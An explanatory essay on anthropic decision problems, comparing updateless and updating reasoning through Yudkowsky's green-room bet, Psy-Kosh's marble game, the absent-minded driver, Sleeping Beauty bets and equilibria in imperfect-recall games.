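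He had first suspected a simpler fault, that he was counting the other copies in green rooms twice, since the $5.60 includes the money they receive and the 90% already reflects how many of them there are. To check, he replaced the dollars with paperclips and the altruist with an agent who wants only for there to be as many paperclips as possible. If the copies in green rooms accept, the experimenter creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. After updating, accepting is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 paperclips. Before updating, it was worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. The conflict remains even though no copy gains or loses anything for herself, so neither selfishness nor altruism can be causing it.

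One might instead question the 90%. SIA gives that figure, and so does SSA if the reference class contains all twenty copies. But SSA with the minimal reference class leaves heads at 50%, because somebody wakes in a green room whatever the digit is. A copy who reasons this way values the bet at −$20 both before and after she wakes, so her plan and her later judgment don't conflict.

### The same conflict with marbles

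That way of avoiding the problem fails when nobody is copied. Psy-Kosh, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post, imagined twenty ordinary people who meet beforehand and can discuss what to do. One bucket holds eighteen green marbles and two red ones, and another holds two green and eighteen red. The unknown digit determines which bucket the experimenter brings. Each person draws a marble without replacement and looks at it in private. The experimenter asks everyone with a green marble about the same bet as before, and again they must all agree. Yudkowsky accepted that the two problems looked equivalent.

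The calculations give the same results as before, but the 90% is now much harder to dispute. If Alice is one of the twenty and draws green, she has ordinary evidence about the bucket. The minimal reference class doesn't let her avoid updating, because only Alice has Alice's memories. In nine tails cases out of ten she draws red. Nobody has her evidence in those cases, so she must rule them out, and she ends up at 90% under every rule. If the green-room problem were a reason not to update on which copy one is, this version would be an equally good reason not to update on the color of a marble.

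The conflict requires several people whose decisions are linked. Suppose the experimenter picks Alice before the draw and will ask only her, and only if she draws green. In advance, a policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × $12 − 0.5 × 0.1 × $52 = +$2.80. Once she has a green marble, accepting is worth +$5.60, so she wants to accept both before and after the draw.

In Psy-Kosh's game, by contrast, the bet can go ahead when Alice draws red. She draws red half the time, and the bucket is then probably the mostly red one. If the others reason as she does, they will accept a bet worth 0.1 × $12 − 0.9 × $52 = −$45.60. Averaging this with the +$5.60 for when she draws green gives −$20. When Alice sees green, she leaves out the −$45.60 because she knows she didn't draw red. But if she had drawn red, the same reasoning would have led the others to say "yes". The other people link the case Alice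 sees to the case she doesn't, as Omega's prediction does in counterfactual mugging.

### What the $5.60 measures

The $5.60 correctly answers a narrower question: whether Alice should accept if the other nineteen people certainly will when asked. If she refuses whenever she draws green, the bet goes ahead only when she draws red, which happens in a tenth of heads cases and nine tenths of tails cases. The group's plan is then worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $12 − 0.5 × 0.9 × $52 = −$22.80, which is $2.80 worse than −$20. She draws green half the time, so each refusal costs the group $5.60 on average, and she should accept if the others are bound to.

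Copies in identical green rooms can't appoint one of themselves to refuse, but each could use a random device and accept with probability p. On heads, all eighteen must accept, and the chance of that is p^18. On tails it is p^2. The policy value is therefore

V(p) = 0.5 × 12p^18 − 0.5 × 52p^2 = 6p^18 − 26p^2

The next table compares this with the value of one green-room copy's "yes", which is 10.8p^17 − 5.2p if the copy uses the updated 90% and each of the others accepts with probability p.

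| Chance p that each copy accepts | Policy value | Value of one copy's "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 |
| 0.5 | −$6.50 | −$2.60 |
| 0.9 | −$20.16 | −$2.88 |
| 0.99 | −$20.48 | +$3.96 |
| 1 | −$20 | +$5.60 |

As p rises from 0, the policy value V falls to −$21.09 at p ≈ 0.955, then rises slightly to −$20 at p = 1. Accepting for certain is a local maximum, better than any policy close to it, but the global maximum is at p = 0, where everyone refuses. The slope of V is 108p^17 − 52p, which is 56 when p = 1. The expected number of copies in green rooms is 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 2 = 10, and 56 shared among ten copies is 5.60 each. So Yudkowsky's sum gives the rate, per copy, at which the policy improves as the copies approach certain acceptance, but it can't show whether they should be near certain acceptance at all.

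Jessica Taylor makes this point in a comment on *Anthropical paradoxes are paradoxes of probability theory*, a forum post about the problem. She considers a copy who updates but considers only what her own answer causes. If the others always refuse, the copy's answer changes nothing, so she may as well refuse. If they always accept, her refusal would cancel the bet, so she should accept. Taylor then uses a standard device from game theory and supposes that every copy sometimes gives the wrong answer by mistake. If each copy refuses 99% of the time, the chance that all the others in green rooms accept is 0.01 on tails, when there is one other, and 0.01^17 on heads, when there are seventeen. The copy's answer then matters almost only on tails, so she should refuse. If each accepts 99% of the time, her answer usually matters either way and heads is more likely, so she should accept. In both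 cases, each copy has reason to keep doing what the others usually do. Taylor adds that the best policy is always one that such an agent can stick to, though not the only one.

Yudkowsky's copies assume that all their answers change together, rather than taking one another's answers as given, so they compare everyone accepting with everyone refusing. The correct value for that comparison is V(1) − V(0), which is −$20, but they use +$5.60.

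### Looking for the error

Someone who says that the advance plan is right still has to explain what went wrong afterwards. *Has anyone solved Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* sets this challenge, and does not accept the answer that UDT or consistency requires the advance plan. In its version, ten people care about a charity. An experimenter flips a coin and makes one of them a "decider" on heads or nine of them deciders on tails. If every decider says "yea", the charity gets $1,000 on tails but $100 on heads. If every decider says "nay", it gets $700 either way. If they disagree, it gets nothing.

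In advance, "yea" is worth 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550, so the group should agree on "nay". A person who then learns that she is a decider assigns tails a probability of 90%, so "yea" looks worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910. If she had learned that she wasn't a decider, a group policy of "yea" would have looked worth 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190, and the two figures average $550.

Several people who took up the challenge objected to the $910 figure because the charity gets $1,000 only if the other eight deciders also say "yea". The calculation does assume this. But assuming instead that the others' answers are independent of hers doesn't by itself make "nay" the right answer. She should then give whichever answer the others are going to give. If they are going to say "yea", for example, "nay" from her is worth only 0.1 × $700 = $70.

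Yudkowsky and Dai both blame updating. Dai goes further than Yudkowsky's original argument by blaming updating in general, with updating on one's own position as a special case, and his account fits the marbles better. An early objection was that game theory has many plans that people later want to abandon, and nobody blames probability theory for those. For example, someone may want to commit herself to punishing a cheat, then find that punishment is no longer worthwhile once the cheating has happened. Dai replied that updating is at fault there too, because the victim treats the cheating as a fact she can no longer affect. He admitted that dropping the update creates a new difficulty when two agents both reason this way, since the cheat can also resolve to cheat whatever the victim does.

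One commenter on the ten-person version doubted that there was any error to find. We could equally ask for the error in refusing to pay Omega in a counterfactual mugging, and there too every line of the arithmetic is correct. The comparison is fair, but the charity problem offers a little more to work with. Nine deciders each claim the whole $1,000 as the result of their own answer, and the 90% has already given tails nine times the weight of heads because it contains nine times as many deciders. The number of deciders enters the sum once through the probability and again through the assumption that they all move together. This is a different double count from the one Yudkowsky suspected, and replacing dollars with paperclips doesn't remove it. (The combination of updating and counting correlated choices still has a defence, in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*.)

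### Dividing the responsibility

If the number of deciders enters twice, one remedy is to take it out once. In conversation with Yudkowsky, Bostrom suggested that each copy should claim only her share of a joint result. On heads, eighteen copies create the paperclip, so each is responsible for 1/18 of it. On tails, two copies destroy three paperclips, so each is responsible for 3/2. Accepting is then worth

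0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.1 paperclips

and the copy refuses. The dollar version gives 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2. Each result is a tenth of the policy value, and ten is the expected number of copies in green rooms. This is no coincidence, because the update multiplies each outcome's weight by the number of deciders in it, and the division cancels that.

Yudkowsky's first reaction was distaste, and it does seem odd for an agent who cares only about paperclips to care about her share of the credit. But the division needn't involve credit. In one reply to the charity puzzle, the experimenter splits the donation among the deciders, who pass it on to the charity. If they all say "yea", a decider expects to handle 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110. If they all say "nay", she expects to handle 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. She therefore prefers "nay", and the ratio of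 the two sums is the same as that of $550 to $700.

Armstrong likewise holds that what a copy should do depends partly on how much responsibility she bears for a joint decision. In the green rooms, a copy refuses if she uses SSA with the minimal reference class and takes full responsibility, or if she uses SIA and divides responsibility. These two approaches give different answers in the marble case, where Alice's credence is 90% under either rule. She accepts if she takes full responsibility and refuses if she divides it.

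Division works only if an agent knows whom to count. A commenter debating with Armstrong devised a case in which two fair coins determine how many people a machine creates. If both land heads, it makes three people, one in each of rooms 1, 2 and 3. For each of the other three results, it makes one person, and each result has a different room. Each person sees a sign that rules out one of the two rooms she is not in, chosen at random. She then chooses a coupon for her favourite charity. Coupon A pays $12 on two heads and nothing otherwise, while coupon B pays $6 on two heads and $2.40 otherwise. The coupons pay only if everyone chooses the same one.

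In advance, A is worth $3 and B is worth $3.30. After reading her sign, a person who uses SIA gives two heads a probability of 1/2. If she divides the two-heads payoffs by three, because three people make the joint choice, A is worth $2 and B $2.20, and she rightly picks B. If she instead counts only the people whose signs match hers, because they have exactly her evidence, A is worth $4.50 and B $3.45, and she picks A. The correct divisor is the number of people whose choices are linked, even if they know different things. Anyone who has worked out that number knows enough to calculate the policy value directly, so I find it hard to see how the division helps her choose an act, though it does explain why the updated sum was wrong.

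### Two probabilities for one coin

*Anthropical paradoxes are paradoxes of probability theory* attributes the conflict to confusing two probabilities. The probability of heads is 90% given that I see green, but 50% given that a decider sees green. The second is 50% because the rules of the bet define a decider as anyone who sees green, and there is at least one however the coin lands. The joint bet depends on what deciders do, so on this view a copy should assess it using the 50% probability, even though she is a decider herself.

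The post supports this with a second bet. Everyone in the experiment also guesses how the coin landed, and personally wins $10 for a correct guess or loses $10 for a wrong one. A person who sees green should guess heads, which has an expected value of 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8 for her, but she should still refuse the joint bet. If she used a 90% probability of heads for both bets, she would accept the joint one, and if she used 50%, she would have no reason to guess heads.

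The second bet is good evidence that the 90% was not a mistake, because someone who forgot the colour of her room would lose money on that bet. But the person in the green room still needs to know which probability to use for each bet. She finds out by asking whose answers determine the payoff and in which cases, which amounts to the policy calculation. A UDT agent compares complete policies and finds that the best one is to guess heads on green, guess tails on red and refuse the joint bet, without needing two probabilities for one coin.

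A commenter on the post argues instead that the joint bet adds up outcomes for the whole group, so it no longer tests what "I" should believe, and that only a bet on one's own interests could do that. This is a reasonable point about belief, but it doesn't resolve Yudkowsky's conflict, because an agent that cares about the group, or about paperclips, still has to answer the experimenter.

### Fallenstein's simple model

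Fallenstein's *simple updateless decision theory* (SUDT) makes the policy calculation easy to write down. It is a toy version of UDT, for use on problems where everyone already agrees what each policy would lead to. The modeller lists the possible worlds ω and their prior probabilities P(ω), the situations in which someone must choose, and the actions available in each situation. An outcome function o(ω, π) gives the result of following policy π in world ω, and u is the utility of that result. SUDT picks the policy that maximises

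Σ P(ω) u(o(ω, π))

With McAllister's formula, the agent must estimate what each policy would lead to, but here the modeller specifies the outcomes as part of the problem. The green-room problem has two worlds, heads and tails, and one situation, waking in a green room. Accepting leads to +12 on heads and −52 on tails, refusing leads to 0 on both, and an agent following SUDT refuses. The marble problem has twenty situations, one for each person who might draw green, and a policy must specify what each of them would do.

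Fallenstein's version of Psy-Kosh's game has a million people and a coin that lands heads only once in a thousand tosses. On heads, Omega asks all of them to choose between H and T. On tails, it picks one person at random and asks only her. Humanity survives if the coin lands heads and everyone chooses H, or if it lands tails and the one person asked chooses T. Otherwise Omega destroys the world.

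If Omega asks you, you should become about 99.9% confident of heads, because it was certain to ask you on heads but had only a one-in-a-million chance of asking you on tails. If you expect everyone to reason alike, H then looks like the way to save humanity. Yet a policy of H saves it with probability 1/1000, compared with 999/1000 for a policy of T. More generally, if n of the million people would choose T, and n is at least one, the chance of survival is 0.999 × n/1,000,000. Humanity would therefore be more likely to survive if slightly more than a thousand people chose T than if everyone chose H.

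Fallenstein calls this the "probably counterfactual mugging". In the original mugging, the agent pays for the sake of a world her evidence has ruled out, whereas here she chooses T for the sake of worlds her evidence has made very improbable. In another version, Omega makes a million copies, puts all of them in green rooms on heads and only one on tails, and asks whoever is in a green room. SUDT then has one situation and two worlds, and the problem has the same form as Fallenstein's version of the counterfactual mugging. Fallenstein points out that this model doesn't mark which situations anyone experiences in a given world, so it hides why anyone would disagree with the answer.

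### Boltzmann brains

Yudkowsky found the case against updating compelling but disliked its implications. A *Boltzmann brain* is a brain that forms by chance out of random matter, with false memories, and usually falls apart at once. In a large and old enough universe, such brains could vastly outnumber the ones that evolved. Nearly all of them would have chaotic experiences, but a few would by chance have exactly the same experiences as you.

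Suppose two cosmological theories seem equally plausible to you at first. On one, most observers are ordinary, and on the other, nearly all of them are Boltzmann brains. Your experience is orderly, which is normal for an ordinary observer and extremely rare for a Boltzmann brain, so you would naturally take it as strong evidence for the first theory. But if the universe is large enough on both theories, somebody has your orderly experience either way. An agent who refuses to go from 50% to 90% on seeing a green room, because somebody was bound to see green, must also refuse to favour the first theory because her experience is orderly. Yudkowsky concluded, half in jest, that if we reject this kind of updating, we should believe we are Boltzmann brains.

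Dai answers that a UDT agent never reaches that conclusion or its opposite. It decides for the ordinary brain and for every Boltzmann brain that shares its input, so it considers only where its decision makes a difference. If it decides to save money for next year, an ordinary person will have the money then, but a Boltzmann brain will no longer exist. Adding a trillion Boltzmann brains to the world doesn't change the comparison between saving and spending, because they contribute nothing to either side.

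This works because Boltzmann brains usually have nothing at stake. Suppose instead that the agent had to choose between a pleasant thought now and a larger benefit next year, and that it cared about the pleasure of every brain that shares its input. A trillion momentary pleasures would then count for a great deal, and the updateless agent would have to take the Boltzmann brains as seriously as someone who believed she was one.

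Dai's answer also concerns only what to do. Yudkowsky had asked for a form of inference that rejects the Boltzmann conclusion, and UDT does not provide one. One reason he gave for not adopting UDT outright was that it can't serve as advice about what to believe, so it leaves the questions about self-location open.

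## Can agents that update reach the best policy unaided?

A UDT agent refuses the green-room bet because it never acts on what it has learned about its own position. This large sacrifice would be unnecessary if an agent that updates would have carried out the best policy anyway. Such an agent should be easiest to find where the copies, or one forgetful person at different times, have the same information and want the same outcomes. To choose in these cases, an agent that updates needs a decision theory and a rule for self-locating credences. Pairing CDT or EDT with SIA or SSA gives four kinds of agent to test.

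### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man planning his drive home along a highway. The second exit takes him home, which is worth 4 to him. The first leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both, he can't turn back and spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The two intersections look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other. LessWrong's wiki entry *absent minded driver dilemma* notes that only his bad memory correlates his two decisions, and that no Omega makes predictions.

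No fixed rule gets him home. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He does better by leaving the matter to chance at each intersection. If he continues with probability p, he gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the policy value is

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of V is 4 − 6p, so the best policy is p = 2/3, which has an expected payoff of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each intersection gives 1.25. Tossing one coin in the bar and following it at both intersections would not help, because that only mixes a payoff of 0 with a payoff of 1. Piccione and Rubinstein credit J. R. Isbell with the general result that randomising can beat every fixed rule only if the agent may pass through the same situation twice without noticing.

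The conflict arises when the driver reaches an intersection. Suppose first that he can't randomise, so he plans to continue. He thinks he is equally likely to be at the first intersection or the second, which makes exiting look worth 2 and continuing only 1. So he wants to exit, although he has learned nothing he didn't foresee in the bar and his tastes haven't changed. But if this reasoning is sound, he would have followed it at the first intersection and left the highway there. He must therefore be at the first intersection now, in which case he should continue.

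### Recalculating at the intersection

Letting the driver randomise doesn't remove the conflict. Under SIA, he weights each intersection by his chance of reaching it, which is 1 for the first and p for the second. His probability of being at the first is then 1/(1 + p), or 3/5 if he is following the best policy. How he uses that probability depends on what he thinks would change if he chose differently.

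Piccione and Rubinstein begin with a driver who keeps his 3/5 confidence that he is at the first intersection and picks a new probability p of continuing, for this intersection and any later one. He now wants to continue with probability 1/3. But someone who continues only a third of the time should be 3/4 confident that he is at the first intersection, so he must recalculate. Repeating the calculation leads to p = 4/9. Calculated in the bar, the value of that policy was only 32/27, or about 1.19.

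An EDT driver with SIA credences treats his choice of p as evidence about where he is as well as about what he does at the other intersection. From the first intersection the drive is worth 4p − 3p², and from the second it is worth 4 − 3p. Weighting these by 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p) gives

(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p)

which is greatest when p is about 0.53. That policy is worth about 1.28 in the bar, so he loses nearly 0.06 by rethinking. A commenter on Dai's forum post *the absent minded driver* derives this formula and explains that it double counts a drive through both intersections, which involves two choices but pays only once. The formula is in fact the policy value doubled and then divided by 1 + p, the number of intersections he can expect to reach. Doubling every payoff doesn't move the peak, but the division does. It favours a lower p, because a driver who tends to exit early has fewer intersections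 over which to average his winnings.

A CDT driver thinks that his choice affects only the intersection in front of him. Let him expect to continue with probability 2/3 at the other one, and let him be 3/5 confident that this is the first. His options are then worth

- exiting: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- continuing: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

He is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the plan he made in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the "modified multiself" approach, which treats the driver at each intersection as a separate self who takes the other's behaviour as given. They prove that, under this approach, the driver never has a reason to abandon a best policy. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, go further and deny that there was ever a paradox. They argue that the considerations in the bar differ from those on the road, but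 that the decision that is optimal in the bar is also optimal on the road.

If the driver continues with probability p at the other intersection, continuing at this one beats exiting by (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The numerator is the slope of the policy value, so he prefers to continue exactly when a slightly higher p would have made a better plan. He is indifferent at p = 2/3 because the slope is zero there, where the policy value is highest.

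With SSA, the EDT driver keeps to the best policy and the CDT driver doesn't, which reverses the earlier result. SSA divides the probability of each complete drive equally among the intersections on it, so the first intersection has a probability of 1 − p/2. At p = 2/3, a CDT driver then values continuing at 5/3 and exiting at 4/3, so he is no longer indifferent between them. Reaching an intersection doesn't rule out any complete drive, so an EDT driver doesn't change the drives' probabilities. He values each p at 4p − 3p², as he did in the bar.

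| Pairing | Probability of continuing | Value in the bar |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| CDT with SSA | about 0.74 | 1.32 |
| EDT with SIA | about 0.53 | 1.28 |
| EDT with SSA | 2/3 | 1.33 |

CDT with SIA belongs in this table in a weaker sense than EDT with SSA. The EDT driver can work out at an intersection that he should continue with probability 2/3. The CDT driver has to know already that this is his rule. He then finds that exiting and continuing are both worth 8/5, so every mixture of them is too, and he has no reason to prefer 2/3 to any other probability. If he can't randomise, neither choice is stable, because he always prefers the action he doesn't expect to take, even though continuing is the better fixed plan. Dai asks why the driver shouldn't just remember the plan, or work it out again at each intersection, and carry it out.

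Piccione and Rubinstein say that committing to the plan made in the bar is "obviously the normative rule of behavior", but they are undecided about whether an agent should assume that its other self's choice is fixed or that it changes with the agent's own. They find some appeal in both assumptions and think neither is universally valid.

### Bets against Sleeping Beauty

A defender of EDT with SIA might dismiss a loss of 0.06, because it is a loss only on average and only by the standards of the man in the bar. A series of bets that loses money however the coin lands is harder to dismiss.

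A change of behaviour after updating doesn't prove that an agent is inconsistent, because the value of accepting a bet can depend on how often it is offered as well as on its odds. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion to *The Absent-Minded Driver*, describes a traveller who has no control over the route. Half the time he ends up at A after one intersection. Otherwise he passes a second, and then ends up at B or C with equal chances. A $30 lottery ticket pays $100 if he reaches C. Buying one ticket at the start is a bad deal, because his chance of reaching C is only a quarter. But if someone offers him a ticket at every intersection, and he can't tell the intersections apart, a policy of buying is worth 1/2 × (−$30) + 1/4 × (−$60) + 1/4 × $140 = +$5. He should therefore refuse a ticket at the start and accept on the road, and he would judge this the same way before setting out and at an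 intersection.

Rachael Briggs's 2010 bets, as paraphrased in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, expose an inconsistency. On Sunday, before a coin toss determines how often Beauty will wake, a bookmaker offers her one bet. He offers her another at each awakening. The small amount ε gives her a reason to accept a bet that would otherwise be exactly fair.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
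| Sunday's bet | +15 + 2ε | −15 + ε |
| Bet at each awakening | −20 + ε | +5 + ε |
| Total if she accepts every bet | −5 + 3ε | −5 + 3ε |

On Sunday, everyone gives heads a probability of 1/2, so the first bet is worth 1.5ε and all four kinds of agent take it. At an awakening, a Beauty who follows EDT and SIA gives heads a probability of 1/3. She also reasons that if she accepts now, she accepts at the other awakening too, so on tails she expects to gain 10 + 2ε. The bet therefore seems to her to be worth 1/3 × (−20 + ε) + 2/3 × (10 + 2ε) = 5ε/3, so she accepts it, and the two days' bets together lose her almost $5 however the coin landed.

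If she follows CDT and SIA, she still assigns heads a probability of 1/3 but counts only the current bet, which is worth about −$3.33, so she refuses. If she follows EDT and SSA, she also refuses, because she assigns heads a probability of 1/2 and a loss of $20 outweighs two gains of $5.

CDT with SSA avoids a sure loss on Briggs's bets, but not on a series of bets in the opposite direction. Piccione and Rubinstein noticed this weakness in 1997, in a problem with the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. In the Sleeping Beauty version, someone offers Beauty a bet at each awakening that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. A CDT agent who gives heads 1/2 values the bet at five cents and accepts every time, so on tails she loses $2. The bookmaker can guarantee a loss by also selling her a fair bet on Sunday that wins $1.55 on tails and loses $1.55 on heads. She then loses 45 cents either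 way. Christopher Hitchcock published a sure-loss argument against CDT agents of this sort in 2004.

The next table gives the value that each kind of agent puts on the two awakening bets, without sweeteners.

| Pairing | Briggs's bet | The reverse bet |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | −$3.33 | −$0.30 |
| CDT with SSA | −$7.50 | +$0.05 |
| EDT with SIA | $0.00 | −$0.97 |
| EDT with SSA | −$5.00 | −$0.45 |

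With a sweetener, EDT with SIA accepts the first bet and CDT with SSA accepts the second, so each suffers a sure loss. The other two pairings, CDT with SIA and EDT with SSA, refuse both bets. EDT with SSA refuses because the values it calculates are the policy values themselves.

### Counting the second awakening once

All of these results follow from how many times the second tails awakening is included in the sum. It should be included once, because Beauty wins or loses the bet a second time. SIA includes it through the probabilities, and EDT includes it through the payoffs. EDT with SIA therefore counts it twice, as the deciders in the charity puzzle do, while CDT with SSA leaves it out.

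A small game in Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows the double counting without a bookmaker. At each awakening, Beauty chooses Left or Right. Left pays 5 on heads, and Right pays 2 at each of the two tails awakenings. In advance, Left is worth 1/2 × 5 = 2.5 and Right is worth 1/2 × 2 × 2 = 2. An EDT agent with SIA credences compares 1/3 × 5 = 5/3 with 2/3 × 2 × 2 = 8/3, and chooses Right. She counts the second tails awakening twice, once in the 2/3 credence and again when she doubles the payoff.

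The computer scientist Paul Christiano makes the same complaint about updating in general, using a case where the number of copies never varies. You are considering a mathematical statement to which you give a probability of 50%. A calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that it is true. Someone offers you a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. Being 99% confident, you ought to refuse. But suppose the universe is so large that it contains N copies of you facing this choice, each with a calculator of her own, and you care about the total winnings of all of them. If the statement is true, 0.99N copies have seen "true" and will bet as you do. If it is false, only 0.01N have. An EDT agent who has updated to 99% therefore values accepting at

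0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 ≈ +$0.88N

and takes the bet. She would accept anything up to odds of 9,801 to 1, as though she were 99.99% confident. With the prior of 50% in place of the 99%, the same sum comes to about −$4.50N, and she refuses.

Christiano says the mistake is using the calculator's report twice, once to form a belief and again to work out how many copies are acting on the same report. An EDT agent with impartial aims can't drop the second use, because EDT requires her to count everyone whose choice is correlated with hers, so Christiano drops the first. He argues that the usual reasons for updating are reasons to bet at certain odds, and that EDT already produces those odds when it starts from the prior. On his view, an updated probability describes the result of an EDT agent's calculation and should not be an input to it.

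Some readers defended the bet by pointing out that if the statement is true, the copies whose calculators wrongly show "false" don't bet on it, so nobody loses. That is correct, but the sum that starts from the prior also leaves those copies out, and it still comes to −$4.50N. Another reader gave an example of where the double count can lead. An agent who cares only about giving money to a charity can spend $10 on a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100. She plans to celebrate any win by making 1,000 copies of herself, each in her current state of mind. Under SIA, once she has adopted this plan, she should be 91% confident that she has already won, because most people who share her evidence exist only after a win. She therefore values the plan at $91 for the charity and prefers it to donating the $10, although the ticket's expected payout is only $1.

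Christiano's argument depends on the impartial aims. If you care only about your own winnings, your copies' winnings don't count, and you wouldn't risk $1,000 for a 99% chance of $1. One defence of EDT with updating accepts all of this arithmetic but denies that agents who have updated are bound in any way by what looked best beforehand.

### When choices made from within match the plan

These cases suggest a general rule, which Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have worked out for decision problems with imperfect recall, where the agent may forget things she once knew. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) set out the framework in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. A problem is a tree of possible histories, in which chance decides at some branchings and the agent decides at others. The agent's decision points fall into *information sets*, groups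 of points she can't tell apart, and a policy assigns a probability to each action available at each information set. Only the final outcome matters to her.

The framework covers copies as well as forgetful people. Isbell suggested in 1957 that the decision maker might be an organisation whose members have the same interests but act separately on common instructions. Tewolde and colleagues add the case of one computer program running in many places that don't share information.

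Two ways of forming beliefs extend SIA and SSA to these trees. *Generalised thirding* makes the probability of being at a given point proportional to the chance of reaching it, as when the driver assigned 3/5 to the first intersection. *Generalised double halving* is SSA with the minimal reference class. It keeps the prior over complete histories, rules out only those that never enter the present information set, and divides each remaining history's probability equally among the points where the agent might now be.

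The agent then asks whether she could gain by departing from a policy. Under CDT, she imagines acting differently only at her current point and following the policy everywhere else, including at points she can't distinguish from this one. Under EDT, she imagines acting differently at all of these indistinguishable points, which make up her information set, and following the policy elsewhere. A policy is an equilibrium if she never finds that she could gain by departing from it. The central result is that the best policy is always an equilibrium for CDT with generalised thirding and for EDT with generalised double halving. The two kinds of equilibrium coincide if she can never pass through the same information set twice in one history.

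An agent of either kind who knows that she has been following the best policy has no reason to depart from it, so she doesn't need to precommit to it. This result depends on several assumptions, however. She must know the whole tree and be able to randomise afresh at each point. All her copies must rank complete histories in the same way. For EDT, the copies who act as she does must be exactly those who have her evidence. In a case of Conitzer's, copies with different evidence choose alike, and EDT with double halving falls short of the best policy. The result also assumes that the agent's knowledge divides the tree into separate information sets. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board allows knowledge that doesn't divide up this way, as when a driver would recognise one intersection but not the other, and constructs a problem where the best plan is no longer optimal when the agent acts.

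### Settling on a worse policy

Although the theorem shows that a best policy is in equilibrium, a policy in equilibrium need not be best. Consider two copies in identical rooms, each with a button A and a button B. A charity gets $2 if both press A, $1 if both press B, and nothing if they press different buttons. A CDT copy who expects the other to press B will press B herself, because pressing A would leave the charity with nothing. Her credences don't change this, since there are two copies whatever happens.

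If each copy presses A with probability p, the policy is worth 2p² + (1 − p)² dollars on average. This value peaks at $2 when p = 1 and at $1 when p = 0, and the CDT copies can settle on either. They can also be in equilibrium at p = 1/3, where each copy is indifferent between the buttons. This is the worst available policy, and the charity can expect only 67 cents from it.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that CDT with generalised thirding behaves this way in general. Its equilibria are exactly the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points* of the policy value, the policies at which no small shift of probability between actions improves the value to first order. As in the driver's formula, a CDT agent's expected gain from changing one act is the slope of the policy value divided by the expected number of times she faces the choice. She can therefore tell whether a small change to her policy would improve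 it, but not whether a very different policy would be better. Unanimous acceptance in the green rooms was a local maximum but not the best policy.

EDT copies press A, because each compares everyone pressing A with everyone pressing B. With a single information set that the agent is sure to reach, EDT with double halving always finds the best policy, since its calculation is the planner's. With more than one it can get stuck too. In one game from the same work, the agent chooses among L, C and R in one situation, which she may meet twice, and between X and Y in another. Writing l, r, x and y for the probabilities of L, R, X and Y, the policy value is

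5lrx + ry

Choosing R and then Y is worth 1. R is the best choice in the first situation given that she will choose Y, and Y is the best choice in the second given that she always chooses R in the first. Neither kind of agent therefore expects to gain by changing only one part of the policy. But she could expect 5/4 if she tossed a fair coin to choose between L and R and then chose X.

Lower peaks can't arise when the payoffs from separate choices add up. Conitzer shows that in a class of "additive" games, agents who use CDT with SIA always get the highest expected payout, while CDT agents who give heads 1/2 sometimes don't. Beauty's bets are additive because what she wins at one awakening doesn't depend on what she does at the other. The value of her policy is therefore linear in her probability of accepting, so following the slope takes her to the best policy. The driver's problem isn't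 additive, because his payoff depends on his two choices jointly. The same is true of the charity's payoff when the copies press their buttons.

### What it takes to find the best policy

An agent who wants the best policy, not just a stable one, has to compare whole policies, which can take a lot of computation. A policy's value is a polynomial because calculating it involves multiplying the probabilities of successive actions. Tewolde and colleagues show that any polynomial can be the policy value of some game with imperfect recall, so finding the best policy can require maximising any polynomial. This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problems grow. It is NP-hard even for games with a single information set and at most three moves. Efficient methods do exist for an agent who forgets nothing.

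Finding an EDT equilibrium is NP-hard as well. Finding a CDT equilibrium to high precision appears to be easier, since an agent can start from any policy and improve it by gradient ascent, though she may stop at a local optimum that is worse than the best policy. To be sure of finding the best policy, an EDT or CDT agent still has to do the planner's work. An agent who could do that work when choosing could equally well be a UDT agent.

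Later studies of imperfect recall mostly keep the advance viewpoint in some form. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, Halpern and Pass have the players choose their strategies before the game and commit to them. Lambert, Marple and Shoham's *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (2018) extends Piccione and Rubinstein's modified multiself approach to games with several players, and proves that every finite game has an equilibrium of this kind. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) considers whether an agent should judge a departure from her policy by its value from her current position or by its effect on the policy value, and argues for the policy value where the players are teams or AI systems. One reason is that values calculated from her current position are fractions, like the EDT driver's (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p), and in many games the denominator can shrink to zero.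 But an agent who judges departures by the policy value has already stopped using self-locating credences to choose, even if she can change only one act at a time, so her success is not evidence that updating agents do well.

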